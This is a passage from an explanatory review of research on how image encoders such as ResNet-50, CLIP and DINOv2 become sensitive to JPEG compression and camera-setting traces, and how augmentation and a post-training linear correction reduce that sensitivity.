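Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of ships and 100 of dogs, and 60 of the ship photographs and 40 of the dog photographs have high JPEG quality. If subject and quality were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 50 photographs. Each actual count differs from 50 by 10, so *χ*² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8, and Cramér's *V* is √(8/200) = 0.2.

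Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 in the standard ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, and some of the association may be due to chance. Even if settings and categories were unrelated, V would be about √(*c*/*n*) for *c* categories and *n* images, because small categories differ by chance. That is roughly 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Subtracting the squares of these chance values from the squares of the measured ones, then taking square roots, leaves about 0.04 and 0.05, so the larger dataset still seems to have the stronger link.

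The researchers then compared ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and FlexiViT networks pretrained on each dataset. Those trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger and more varied dataset, consistently encoded more about file and camera settings, and the settings interfered more with their classifications. But the training recipes differed slightly, and ImageNet-21k has many more categories, some of which differ only in fine detail. This comparison alone therefore can't show that the JPEG link was responsible.

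### Controlling the link

To test the cause directly, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet-1k category and recompressed all the training images. Each image received its category's setting with a chosen probability, roughly equal to V, and a random setting otherwise. About 45 of the 1,000 categories share each setting, so the setting alone doesn't identify the category even when every image receives its category's setting.

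They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. As the link between JPEG setting and object class became stronger, probes predicted the setting more accurately from the network's features, and the setting interfered more with classification. On ordinary test images, accuracy hardly changed with weak links but fell noticeably with strong ones. When the test images had the same link as the training images, accuracy rose instead, evidently because the network had learned to use the compression to recognise objects.

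This is strong evidence that the link can cause the sensitivity, because the images, architecture and overall mix of JPEG settings stayed the same. Two ViTs gave similar results, as did resizing the images instead of recompressing them. But the artificial links were mostly much stronger than those in real datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that ImageNet's weak natural link has a large effect.

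Networks trained on images whose JPEG compression was strongly linked to their categories also became better at encoding resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although nobody had linked those to the categories. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to use fine pixel-level signals in general.

A strong JPEG link also changed where in the network probes could best read JPEG settings. In an ordinary ResNet-50, probe accuracy peaked after the third of five blocks and then fell, much as image frequencies were easiest to read in the middle of CLIP and DINOv2. With the strong link, accuracy kept rising in the deeper blocks. Early layers may therefore register compression with or without the link, while training determines whether later layers keep the information.

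### Sensitivity without a link

Another experiment is harder to explain with shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images of the ImageNet categories generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The settings therefore couldn't predict the category, but a probe still identified the JPEG settings of test photographs with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

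The researchers suggest that the generator had imitated traces from its own training photographs. That's possible, but a simpler explanation is that training doesn't teach a network to ignore compression if compression never varies in the training data. The controlled experiment also fits this explanation. A probe could hardly recover the JPEG settings from a network trained with random settings, and did worse than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Random recompression breaks the link between compression and category, but it also makes compression vary within each category.

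The overall mix of settings was the same each time, so lack of variation can't explain why sensitivity rose with the strength of the link. Both causes probably matter. An encoder may represent traces because it hasn't learned to ignore them, and rely on them more when they help with its task.

### Camera settings in captioned photographs

Captioned photographs have no category labels, so Stojnić and colleagues used the subjects of the captions. They took about 40 million images with Exif records from Re-LAION-2B, a revised version of LAION-2B, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings differed between topics. For example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

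They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each. One was a random sample, in which V between topics and camera settings was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166. (These values aren't comparable to those for ImageNet, because they describe different traces and use different categories.)

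A ResNet-50 was trained on each set with CLIP's objective. The strongest link consistently produced the most interference from camera and file settings, while the weakest tended to produce the least. The network trained with the weakest link was also the best at classifying ImageNet photographs, and the one trained with the strongest was the worst. A small ViT and a small ConvNeXt gave consistent results.

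The link was less clearly related to how accurately probes could read the settings from the features. The camera link may be partly visible to people, because a wide aperture blurs the background and a long lens makes distant things look closer together.

The three datasets were the same size, so these results are the best evidence that a captioned dataset's composition affects an encoder's sensitivity to traces. They don't show what would happen if the dataset grew while the link stayed the same.

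### Augmentation during training

Ramos and colleagues suspected that heavy recolouring and blurring during self-supervised training explained much of the difference between the families, since CLIP's standard training lacks both. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on about 15 million captioned photographs, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced how well probes could predict how a file had been processed and how much that processing affected classification. The effect was smaller and less consistent for camera settings.

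Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP encodes less about JPEG compression than other caption-trained encoders, though it is also trained without heavy augmentation. Ramos and colleagues don't explain this exception.

Stojnić and colleagues tested the augmentations on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. Adding blur alone noticeably reduced the model's sensitivity to file processing and slightly lowered its accuracy, but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera settings. Colour changes, blur and greyscale together reduced both sensitivities.

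This suggests that camera traces aren't confined to high frequencies. A camera that makes every picture slightly warmer or higher in contrast leaves a trace at low frequencies too. Average colour was the main low-frequency shortcut in the terrain photographs as well. But Stojnić and colleagues didn't filter the traces by frequency, so this is an inference. Blurring also affects only some of the training images, so the network could still have learned fine camera traces from the rest.

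### Correction after training

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so Stojnić and colleagues also developed a correction for finished ones. They leave the encoder frozen and add a linear layer that transforms its output. They recompress ImageNet photographs with known JPEG settings, then alternate between two steps ten times:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed output.
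2. Keep that classifier fixed and adjust the added layer so that the classifier's predictions become as uncertain as possible. At the same time, push apart images that share a JPEG setting and keep each vector close to its original.

The table compares this correction with augmentation for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Gap" is the accuracy difference, in percentage points, between the helpful and harmful arrangements of JPEG settings or camera types. The other figures are percentages.

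| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Camera manufacturer identified | JPEG gap | Camera gap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Correction | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Both remedies reduced the interference more than they reduced the information. With the two combined, the JPEG gap nearly disappeared, but a probe could still identify the JPEG setting more often than the 17% expected from guessing. The correction can reduce interference without erasing the information because a linear layer can shrink the directions in which compression changes the vectors. Those directions then have little effect on which images count as similar, but a probe can still read them unless the layer removes them completely.

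Even without a remedy, an extreme arrangement of JPEG settings changed this network's accuracy by less than 3 points. This is one reason not to assume that the results for the most sensitive CLIP encoders hold for all networks.

The correction also reduced sensitivity in CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and label-trained encoders, and accuracy generally stayed the same or improved slightly. Although it used only JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera settings. This fits the finding that a JPEG link made networks more sensitive to other traces. In pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) proposes a related approach that uses matched images of tissue from different scanners and stains to improve encoders after pretraining.

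Reducing sensitivity to traces can also help with unfamiliar images. The correction often improved accuracy on damaged photographs, artistic versions and sketches, especially for the encoders most sensitive to traces, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse. Augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain is weaker evidence about traces, because training on greyscale images helps with sketches regardless of its effect on traces.

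Sensitivity to camera and file traces helps with some tasks, such as detecting generated images. A ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet distinguished real from generated images with an average accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained with strong JPEG links did noticeably better. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity partly explains why CLIP's features are good at detecting generated images.

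### Larger datasets and the remaining link

Collecting more photographs from the same sources weakens accidental links between subjects and camera or file traces, but doesn't remove systematic ones. If wildlife photographers mostly use long lenses, a hundred times as many wildlife photographs will contain the same association. A larger dataset removes a systematic link only if the added data breaks it, for example by including many photographs of the same subjects from different cameras and websites. Otherwise, augmentation has to destroy the trace or train the network to ignore it.

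The differences between encoder families fit this account, but they are weak evidence for it. Many of the most sensitive encoders were trained on roughly a billion or more captioned images, and DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions, but the encoders also differ in resolution, architecture, objective and augmentation. For instance, the label-trained ConvNeXts took 384-pixel images and the label-trained ViTs 224-pixel images, so the ConvNeXts may have encoded more about compression simply because they received more fine detail.

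A self-supervised encoder can be less sensitive to compression and still respond strongly to other low-level properties such as colour. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, dataset and training configuration, and found that DINO responded more to colours and styles, while CLIP captured more about object categories and text.
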